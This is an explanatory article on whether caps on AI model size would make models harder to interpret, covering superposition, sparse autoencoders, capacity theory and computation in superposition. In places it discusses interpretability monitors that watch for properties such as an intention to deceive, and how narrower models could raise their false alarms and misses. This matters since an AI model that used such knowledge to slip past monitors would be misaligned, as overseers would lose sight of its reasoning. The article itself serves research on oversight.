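# Would Caps on Model Size Make AI Models Harder to Interpret?

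## What a size cap limits and what it means to interpret a model

A cap on model size is a rule or agreement that keeps AI developers from building models beyond a set scale. People who favour caps want to lower the risk of catastrophe from systems that nobody can yet reliably control. A cap may limit the number of weights in a model, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training it, or how well it predicts text, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

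One objection is that caps could make models harder to understand from the inside. The argument is that a capped model has fewer weights and narrower layers, but still has to represent a great many properties of text to predict it well. More of those properties therefore share the same internal space, so a researcher who examines any one part of the network finds a mixture. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that overlap between concepts makes the workings of a model harder to trace.

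If that is right, a cap meant to allow more time for understanding AI would also make AI harder to understand. But the argument may not hold, because a cap doesn't necessarily make layers narrower, a less able model may have fewer properties to represent, and "harder to understand" can mean at least three different things.

### Weights, width and training compute

A language model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using other numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. The list is called the activation vector, and it changes with every token. Its length is the model's width, m, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

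Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately, through a row of units that researchers call neurons, usually four for every dimension of width. In this standard design the attention part holds about 4m² weights and the feed-forward part about 8m², which gives the rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used for the number of parameters N:

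N ≈ 12 × layers × m²

The count leaves out the table that converts tokens into vectors. Because the count grows with the square of the width, cutting N to a quarter at constant depth halves the width. A developer could instead keep the width and remove three quarters of the layers, and might lose little performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By the rule above, those models have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, though the first is 2.7 times as wide. A cap on parameters therefore limits width only loosely. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) starts from the same observation, treats the parameter count as the true limiting factor, and works out how changing a model's shape affects the packing of features.

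Loss is the standard score for text prediction. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking among four equally likely options. Lower is generally better for both. However, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 paper, shows that the lower-perplexity model is not always the more accurate one, because a model that becomes more confident must also become proportionately more accurate before its score improves. The figures also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits"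 for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a direct comparison misleading.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how each weight should change afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, and with D training tokens the total is

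C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so would training a model a tenth the size on ten times the text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives this direct tradeoff between parameters and tokens from the formula. For current scale, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

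A parameter cap limits N. A compute cap limits C and lets the developer choose between a larger model and more text. A loss cap limits how low the loss may go until the developer has met further conditions, and it sets no direct limit on size.

### Features and the tools for finding them

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to go beyond watching models' outputs and understand what they learn and why they behave as they do. Most of this work involves looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that the activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. This is an approximation, and the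 paper lists cases where it fails.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so the obvious approach of looking for a feature in a single neuron works only occasionally. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of them.

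The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, superposition, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up some of the others active at the same time, an error called interference. But superposition is only one of several causes of polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without superposition, using two features and two neurons. Each feature starts on its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Finding more polysemantic neurons in small models would therefore not be enough to show that their feature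 directions overlapped more.

Researchers have several ways to study more than one neuron at a time. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the model's activations, such as the length of the sentence the model is processing. A person has to think of the property first, and a probe's success shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

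A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without needing such a list of properties. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions. For a layer 1,000 dimensions wide, the dictionary might hold 16,000 directions, with about 50 in use on any one token. The SAE is trained to reproduce the original vector closely while using few directions. Researchers then look at the passages on which a direction is active and try to label it. For example, they label a direction "French" if it is active only on French text.

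The usual check on the reproduction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Write h for the activation vector, ĥ for the SAE's version of it and h̄ for the average vector over many tokens. Then

FVU = (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average vector. At an FVU of 0.2, the SAE fails to reconstruct a fifth of the variation in the layer, so it can't show what the model does with that fifth. A low FVU doesn't guarantee good labels either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests of whether features are meaningful.

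Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Okafor" followed "Professor" earlier, the model predicts "Okafor" after the next "Professor". One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A second head, in a later layer, finds the earlier token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token as the prediction.

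These tools support claims of very different strength, which Shi and colleagues grade on a six-level scale. The weakest claim is that some information is present in the activations. The middle levels claim that a tool reads out a feature accurately, recovers its actual direction, and can swap in a reconstruction without changing what the model does. The strongest claims are that altering a feature changes behaviour by the expected route, and that the whole account predicts cases it was never fitted to. A smaller model could do better than a larger one at one level and worse at another, so calling one model "more interpretable" is ambiguous unless the level is specified.

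### Entanglement, volume and tool cost

The objection to caps is mostly about entanglement, which is how much each feature overlaps with others and therefore how much interference there is when someone tries to read it. Entanglement depends on the number of features relative to the space available, so even a very small model can be badly entangled.

Volume is a separate burden. It is the total number of features, circuits and interactions between them that there are to explain. Even if every feature in a large model were perfectly clean, there could still be more features than any team could go through.

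Tool cost is the money and time that existing methods take on a given model, and the accuracy they lose on it. Barez and colleagues note that analysing large models takes much more time and resources, since the relevant computation may be spread over many components. Some of the increase comes from tools that must grow with the model. An SAE with 16 directions per dimension of width needs about 32m² weights for a layer of width m, which is 32 million for a width of 1,000 and 512 million for a width of 4,000.

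One of these burdens can grow while the other shrinks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small model represents 20,000 features in a width of 1,000, and a large one represents 40,000 in a width of 4,000. The small model is more entangled, with 20 features per dimension to the large model's 10, but it has half as many features to explain. Which model is easier to interpret depends on the interpreter's goal. Someone monitoring a model for one dangerous property, say an intention to deceive, cares most about entanglement, because interference produces false alarms and misses. Someone who wants a complete account of the model also has to care about volume.

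Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly, although larger models are commonly expected to be harder to interpret. This is evidence about entanglement but not about volume. The company tested models it had built to be interpretable, and ordinary models may behave differently.

### Equal ability or unequal ability

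The answer also depends on which models one compares. The simplest comparison is between a small and a large model from the same family, each at its own level of ability, where the small one will normally be weaker. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is a key contributor to loss, so some of that difference may come from crowding. This comparison applies if a cap works as its supporters hope and developers end up with less able models.

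The other comparison sets a large model against a small one of equal ability. It applies if developers make up for the lost size in some other way, most simply by training on more text. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss in terms of both parameters (N) and training tokens (D). With the constants in the paper's summary, a model with one billion parameters and 5 billion training tokens reaches the same loss as a model half its size trained on about 13 billion tokens, and the smaller model needs about 30% more computation. Once the larger model has trained on more than about 8 billion tokens, no amount of text would bring the half-size model to the same loss under this formula. The constants come from small models of 2020, so the exact figures are out of date, but developers can still use more text to make up for a smaller model.

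Models with the same loss can differ in ability, however. Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic's figures give OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 almost the same loss, but ability scores of 127 and 142.5. A study that treated models with equal loss as equally able could therefore misjudge their abilities considerably.

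The comparison between the two invented models from earlier changes a lot if the developer trains the small one to match the large one's ability. At its own level of ability, the small model had half as many features as the large one but twice as many per dimension. If matching the large model takes the same 40,000 features, the small model will have 40 per dimension against the large model's 10, and it will no longer have fewer features overall. It may need fewer than 40,000, though, since a well-trained small model might do without many features that the large one has but hardly uses.

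## How a narrower network packs its features

The objection to caps rests on the assumption that a narrower network keeps most of its features and packs them closer together. But the network could instead leave some features out, and the rest would then overlap no more than before. Most research on this question uses toy models, which are networks small enough for researchers to know every feature and inspect every direction.

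### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves. Each input to their network is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how much an error on that feature costs. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x from it:

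h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The network reads feature i back by measuring how far h points along Wᵢ, adding a constant bᵢ, and applying the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

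Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly this form:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out, which is zero when every direction has length 1. The right-hand sum is the loss from interference, which is zero when no two directions overlap. With more features than dimensions, the two sums can't both be zero. A network without the ReLU has the lowest loss when it gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, so it never uses superposition.

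The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. When only one is active, the other reads as negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. The network makes a mistake only when both are active and cancel out. For features that are either 0 or 1 and are active with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate an expected error of 2p² if the features share the dimension, and p if the network keeps one and drops the other. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. For features active 5% of the time, it cuts the error tenfold.

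Elhage and colleagues then trained many networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The networks dropped the second feature when it mattered little and gave it the whole dimension when it mattered a lot. At intermediate importance, the two features shared the dimension if they were sparse enough. The change from one outcome to another was abrupt. Networks with five features and two dimensions behaved similarly. They kept only two features when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

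The result most relevant to caps comes from a larger version with 400 equally important and equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues report that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, provided there are far more features than dimensions. This counts against the objection, because the number of features sharing each dimension depends on sparsity and not on width. A network half as wide would learn half as many features, each about as entangled as before.

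### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat width as a budget that training divides among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 0 for one the network has dropped. Each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its width. If a layer of width 1,000 represents 40,000 features, they get at most 1/40 of a dimension each on average.

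The loss is lowest when a little extra capacity would reduce it at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature keeps a whole dimension to itself if extra capacity would still reduce the loss faster than λ at that point, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss more slowly than λ. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns, so that the first tenth of a dimension reduces the loss more than the last tenth.

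To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved one small network exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, using fewer neurons than there are inputs. Whether features share depends on their kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its variance (for a feature that averages zero). A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. At 3 or below, the network gives whole dimensions to the most important features and drops the others. Above 3, a feature with importance v shares if

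2λ/(κ − 1) < v < λ

Sparse features have high kurtosis because they are nearly always zero and occasionally large. A feature that equals +1 or −1 on 1% of inputs, and zero on the rest, has a kurtosis of 100. At that kurtosis, features share across a roughly fifty-fold range of importance. The threshold of exactly 3 is specific to this network and its squared inputs, so it may not hold elsewhere.

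Narrowing the layer raises λ, so some features that had a dimension to themselves begin to share, those already sharing get less, and the least important may drop out. If all features are equally important, none drops out and each gets m/n of a dimension, so halving the width halves every share. But the network that Elhage and colleagues trained learned half as many features at half the width. The two toy models therefore differ on whether a narrower layer packs the same features more tightly or represents fewer of them, and the objection to caps depends on which of these happens.

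### A fourfold cut in width

If a network does keep its features, geometry determines how much more they must overlap. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions and write the overlap of every pair into an n × n table. The diagonal holds n ones, since each direction overlaps fully with itself, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are above zero, because the directions span only m dimensions. The squared entries of the table add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, and that total is smallest, at n²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives the lowest possible mean squared overlap, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that mean:

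largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√m and the mean squared overlap is about 1/m. Randomly chosen directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so no arrangement can lower the average by much in a very crowded layer.

Suppose a cap cuts a model's parameters 16-fold and the developer keeps the number of layers. Parameters grow with the square of width, so a width of 4,096 becomes 1,024. If 100 features are active on a given token, each with a strength of 1, a researcher who reads an inactive feature picks up a small positive or negative overlap from each of them. Each overlap has a variance of about 1/m, where m is the width, so their sum has a variance of about 100/m. The cut raises this variance from about 0.024 to 0.098, and the typical error, which is its square root, doubles from 0.16 to 0.31.

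Doubling the error can far more than double the number of mistakes. Suppose a monitor flags any feature that reads above 0.5. If the interference follows a bell curve, an inactive feature's chance of triggering a false alarm rises from about 0.07% to 5.5%. With 100,000 inactive features, that means roughly 70 false alarms on one token before the cut and 5,500 after it, when only 100 features are active.

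The damage is smaller if the developer also removes layers. In the Chinchilla models, a family of language models built to study scaling, the larger models are both wider and deeper. Liu and colleagues infer from these models that the number of parameters grows as width raised to a power of about 2.52. Under that rule, a 16-fold cut in parameters reduces the width only threefold.

| Model | Width | Interference variance | Typical error | False alarms among 100,000 inactive features |
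|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| One sixteenth of the parameters, narrower and shallower | 1,363 | 0.073 | 0.27 | about 3,200 |
| One sixteenth of the parameters, same depth | 1,024 | 0.098 | 0.31 | about 5,500 |

If a developer shrank the model only by removing layers, the width would stay at 4,096 and the result of this calculation would not change.

The figures assume that the smaller model has as many active features per token as the larger one, and that the features' directions are unrelated. Real features often occur together, and networks make use of this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model of the same design on real text. Its features were the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia. In a narrow layer, related words formed clusters with similar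 directions. Interference from "December" then helps the network reconstruct "Christmas", since the two words often appear in the same passage. The clusters were distinct at a width of 200 and weaker at 800.

This kind of interference is less helpful to a researcher, because a reading of the "Christmas" feature would rise in any passage about December, even one that didn't mention Christmas. Prieto and colleagues point out that interference lines up less well with the signal on text whose word patterns differ from those in training. The simple calculation may therefore overstate the harm to the network on ordinary text, but it is less likely to do so on unusual text, which a safety monitor particularly needs to read correctly.

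### Knowing less or blurring more

Liu and colleagues found a way to push one toy model into either response. They kept the basic design but made some features much more common than others. In many of their experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/iᵅ, so frequency falls more steeply when α is larger. They then varied weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

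With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and left out the rest. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. They also tried negative weight decay, which in their version pushes every feature direction towards length 1. The network then represented nearly all the features in overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition. At the same width, networks in strong superposition had lower loss than those in weak superposition.

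Extra width reduced loss for different reasons in the two regimes. Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss came from missing features, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common the next features to be added were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell as 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the width. Under strong superposition, the loss came from squared overlaps between features, which shrink as 1/m, so the loss also fell as 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies.

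The objection to caps therefore depends on strong superposition. In that case, a smaller model keeps its features but represents them less distinctly, so a researcher has just as many to explain and more trouble reading each one. Under weak superposition, a smaller model mainly has fewer features, so there is less to explain, and each feature is about as easy to read as before.

To see which case describes real language models, Liu and colleagues examined four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the matrix that turns a model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. This matrix has one direction per token, so more than 50,000 directions share at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions were in strong superposition, and their mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m.

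The team also fitted the models' loss as the sum of a part that falls as a power of width and a part that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted power was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 expected under strong superposition. With that fitted power, cutting width fourfold multiplies the width-dependent part of the loss by about 3.5. An estimate from the Chinchilla models gave a similar power, 0.88 ± 0.06.

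This is evidence for blurring, but it comes from an unusual part of the model. Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features and look only at the output layer, where a model needs a usable direction for every token in its vocabulary and dropping one would hurt performance badly. A middle layer doesn't have to represent "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", so it may leave features out when the network is narrower. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what drives loss in the rest of the network.

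Depth also complicates the fit, because the wider models in these families have more layers, so the fitted power mixes the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from limited width and part from limited processing across layers, and that the two parts happen to be similar in size. They add that between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers have mostly added layers. A cap in that range might therefore reduce a model's depth more than its width.

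The 1/m law also depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall, which α measures. In the toy model, the exponent was about 1 when α was below roughly 1.5, and about 2(α − 1) above that. Tokens have an α close to 1, within the range where the law held, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure α for more abstract features.

Rare features overlap with others more than common ones do. In a network of width m, at most about m²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps near the minimum, and in the toy model those directions went to the most frequent features. The limit is about 8.4 million directions at a width of 4,096 and about 520,000 at 1,024. If a dangerous property is also rare, its direction could be among the first to overlap more with others as the network narrows.

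Every model in the study was in superposition, even the smallest. A cap would therefore change how entangled a model's features are, but no model in this size range would have fully separate features. Liu and colleagues do not explain why language models end up in the strong regime even though developers commonly train them with weight decay, which had the opposite effect in the toy model. They recommend that developers encourage superposition because it could let smaller models perform as well as larger ones, and a cap on parameters would give developers another reason to do so.

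### Mixing that has other causes

More width does not guarantee that each neuron will respond to only one feature. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which some neurons came to respond to several features even though the networks had at least as many neurons as features. This effect, called incidental polysemanticity, can begin when the random weights at the start of training happen to favour the same neuron for two features. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep both features on that neuron.

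By a rough calculation, if 1,000 features each settled at random on one of 4,000 neurons, about 125 pairs of features would share a neuron by chance. With 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs would. A narrower layer would make these accidents more common too. Changing the starting weights or the training penalty might reduce them, but it would not remove superposition, which arises when a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

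Pavan Katta's note *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* questions whether width is the right measure of crowding. It compares two models with the same number of parameters, the same training data and nearly the same loss. One is twice as wide as the other and has a quarter as many layers. The note assumes that equally good models learn the same features (universality) and that each layer holds an equal share of them.

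Suppose both models learn 1.2 million features. The deep one has 48 layers of width 1,000, so it holds 25,000 features per layer, or 25 per dimension. The shallow one has 12 layers of width 2,000, so it holds 100,000 per layer, or 50 per dimension, which means the wider model packs its features twice as tightly. Tighter packing requires sparser features, but how often a feature occurs depends on the text, and both models trained on the same text. Katta concludes that either superposition within single layers is not a complete theory of how networks represent features, or equally good models don't learn the same features.

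The argument depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the deep model is already packed as tightly as sparsity allows. If it isn't, the shallow model could be twice as crowded without any contradiction. The second is that each feature belongs to one layer, but a feature can persist as the activation vector passes from layer to layer. If all 1.2 million features were present in every layer, the deep model would have 1,200 per dimension and the shallow one 600, so the wider model would be less crowded. Katta considers a related possibility, that features are spread over several layers at once, and notes that the number of features would then have to grow faster than the number of neurons.

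So two developers could meet the same parameter cap with models of different shapes, and current theory isn't enough to determine with certainty which would be more entangled. That depends on how many layers features persist through.

### What a better readout could recover

The calculations so far assume the simplest way of reading a feature, which is to measure how far the activation vector points along one direction. Other methods can read features that are packed much more tightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, compare the width that different methods need when at most k of n features are active at once.

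A linear readout uses one fixed direction per feature. Guaranteeing an error below ε for every combination of k active features requires each overlap between directions to stay below about ε/k, because all k overlaps could push the same way. Keeping n directions that far apart takes a width of about (log n)/(ε/k)², which is proportional to k² log n for a fixed ε. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better. For a fixed ε, the required width is still at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k). Adding a constant and a ReLU after the readout does not improve this rate.

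Sparse optimization instead looks for the feature strengths that exactly reproduce the observed activation vector with the smallest total. Because it considers all the features together, it can attribute an odd reading on one feature to other active features. With suitable feature directions, a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough for k active features out of n. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the width required, whereas it almost quadruples the width a linear readout needs.

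Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a linear readout usually does far better than the worst case. If the feature directions are random, the k overlaps mostly cancel, and their sum grows with √k instead of k. A width proportional to k log n is then enough for any given set of active features, with high probability.

The required widths differ greatly. With 100,000 features, 100 of them active, an acceptable error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination needs a width of about 2.2 million. Vompa's formula gives about 13,400 if there is no other noise. For sparse optimization, the width is k log(n/k), or about 690, times a constant that the general result doesn't specify. So a width of 1,024, at which the simple monitor produced thousands of false alarms,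 might or might not be enough for a better method.

Width would still matter with a better method. If the number of features stays fixed, cutting width to a quarter roughly halves the number of simultaneously active features that a linear readout is guaranteed to handle, and cuts the number for sparse optimization to about a quarter. Sparse optimization loses a larger share but starts from a much higher number. These results cover only reading features that a layer already stores, and computing new features from packed ones puts further demands on the network.

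Standard SAEs do not get the full advantage. Their encoder finds all the feature strengths in a single pass, using a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, so Vompa places them in the same class as linear readouts. A transformer has many layers and could in principle refine its reading of a feature step by step. If models do this, they could use features packed too densely for an ordinary SAE to read. A capped model might then work well while the usual tools failed on it. Vompa describes the link between this theory and real language models as speculative.

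Vompa also tested SAEs that refine their estimates over several steps, on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. Vompa replaced the layer's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose. A standard SAE raised the loss by 0.100. A version that repeatedly corrected all its estimates at once did about as well after 4 rounds (0.098) and worse after 16 (0.132). Another version, which finds the strongest feature, subtracts it and looks for the next, raised the loss by only 0.041. Vompa attributes this version's success to the fact that a few very strong features in language models can hide the weaker ones.

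Better tools could therefore recover some of what a narrower layer loses, but the successful version took roughly 16 times as much computation as the standard SAE. The guarantees for sparse optimization also apply only when the researcher already knows the direction of every feature, whereas an SAE has to learn the directions from the same crowded activations it is used to interpret.

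## How many parameters a computation needs

A layer can store many more features than it can compute, because computing new features also requires weights to determine which stored features combine. When a fixed number of features are active at once, the width needed for storage grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a layer of width m can store exponentially many sparse features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a much lower limit on the number of features a layer can compute, of order m²/log m, for certain families of logical tasks.

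A parameter cap directly limits the number of weights. If real models are near a limit of this kind, a capped model would have to compute fewer features, regardless of how many it could store.

### Counting the possible tasks

In Adler and Shavit's main task, each feature is either on or off. The network receives d input features and, for each pair in a list of d′ pairs, must output whether both features are on (their logical AND). The outputs must follow the order of the list. If one pair is "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", the output is a new feature for French text that mentions a dog. The same architecture must work for any list, with only the weights changing.

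The lower bound comes from counting. A set of d′ pairs can go in d′! different orders (d′ × (d′ − 1) × … × 1), and each order is a different task, because output number 7 then stands for a different pair. Two tasks can't use the same weights, since a network with the same weights always behaves in the same way. But B bits of weights allow only 2ᴮ settings. So 2ᴮ must be at least d′!, which gives

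B ≥ log₂(d′!) ≈ d′ log₂ d′ − 1.44d′

For a million outputs, this comes to about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per output.

Adler and Shavit show that the bound still has order d′ log d′ even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Each test input turns on exactly one of the listed pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random, most would not be on the list, and a network that always output zeros would look nearly perfect. They then keep only orderings that differ from each other on many test inputs, so that even a network with errors matches one ordering better than any other.

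To convert bits to neurons, suppose the network has a fixed number of layers, each with m × m weights, and each weight holds a fixed number of bits. Then m² must be at least of order d′ log d′, so the width m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). Solving for d′ gives the ceiling of order m²/log m.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit. It has about √d′ × log d′ neurons and makes no errors when at most two input features are on. In the simplest case, where no input belongs to many pairs, each output gets its own random set of neurons, and the weights connect both of its inputs to that set. A negative bias cancels the effect of one active input, so the set responds only when both inputs are on. The sets overlap, which creates noise. The network removes this noise by averaging over each set and replacing small values with zero.

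If a cap cut a model's width from 4,096 to 1,024 at constant depth, the m²/log m ceiling would fall about 13-fold, while width would fall fourfold. If both models computed as many features as the ceiling allowed, the smaller one would have far fewer features to explain and about a third as many per dimension. Each reading would still be noisier if as many features were active at once as in the larger one, but this counts against the assumption that a smaller model has to fit in everything a larger one computes.

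However, the theorem covers only an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, and one particular task may need far fewer bits. If the pairs always came in alphabetical order, the weights wouldn't have to encode the order. When the outputs may come in any order and the network may make errors, Adler and Shavit prove only a bound proportional to d′. The size of the construction also grows exponentially with the number of active features. And a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training would find them.

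Adler and Shavit use their bound to infer a limit on how far developers can prune, quantize or distil a model. But a compressed model only has to imitate one existing model on the inputs people give it. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound would apply to pruning or distillation only if the model's task and parameter count met the theorem's assumptions.

Adler and Shavit also suggest how a similar bound might work for language models. If training one architecture on different shufflings of the same text produced a clearly different model for every shuffling, the weights would need about r log r bits for a text of r words. They don't prove that the models would differ. With 100 billion parameters and a text of 10 trillion words, the models couldn't all differ, because r log r is about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits and 100 billion 16-bit weights hold only 1.6 × 10¹² bits.

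### Half a million operations in 10,000 neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of every possible pair of inputs. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. It outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 inputs this takes 499,500 neurons, each easy to interpret.

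Their construction shares neurons instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the layer has 10,000 neurons.

1. Connect each neuron to each input at random, with a probability of 5% and a weight of 1. Each neuron then receives about 50 inputs, and any two inputs have about 25 neurons in common.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron outputs 0 if none or one of its inputs is on, 1 if two are on, and 2 if three are on.
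3. To read "A and B", average the outputs of the neurons that receive both A and B.

When three inputs are on, including A and B, all 25 shared neurons output at least 1, and their average output is about 1.05. If A is on and B is off, a shared neuron fires only if it also receives one of the other two active inputs, so the average is about 0.1. If A and B are both off, the average is below 0.01. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore gives the right answer for nearly every pair. The method depends on sparsity, because with 20 inputs on, the average would be 0.95 even with A on and B off.

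This layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron, and no neuron is dedicated to a single AND. Each neuron responds to about 1,225 pairs, so the texts that activate it would have little in common. Switching off a neuron also reveals little, because it lowers the reading for each of those pairs by only about 4%. A researcher who knows the connections and the meaning of every input can read any AND by the construction's method, but someone who starts from a trained model has to discover both.

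Hänni and colleagues prove that the required width grows only as the eighth power of log d when the d inputs each have their own dimension, and roughly as √d when the inputs are in superposition. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's bound, because computing all pairs is a single fixed task with no list to encode. Any choice among the pairs happens later, in the readout. The theorem is little use for estimating practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ d is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs.

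Hänni and colleagues also found that a suitable linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with purely random weights. This is a problem for interpretability because a probe could detect "French text that mentions a dog" in a model that never uses that combination. They advise caution in estimating how many SAE features a model uses.

### Whether trained networks compute this way

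In *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), small networks learned the all-pairs task by ordinary training, with 100 inputs and usually three of them on. Their solution involved even more mixing than the theoretical one, because every neuron contributed to every AND. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to the weight they give each input. Adding the outputs of neurons whose two weights match, and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights differ, gives a result near zero unless both inputs are on.

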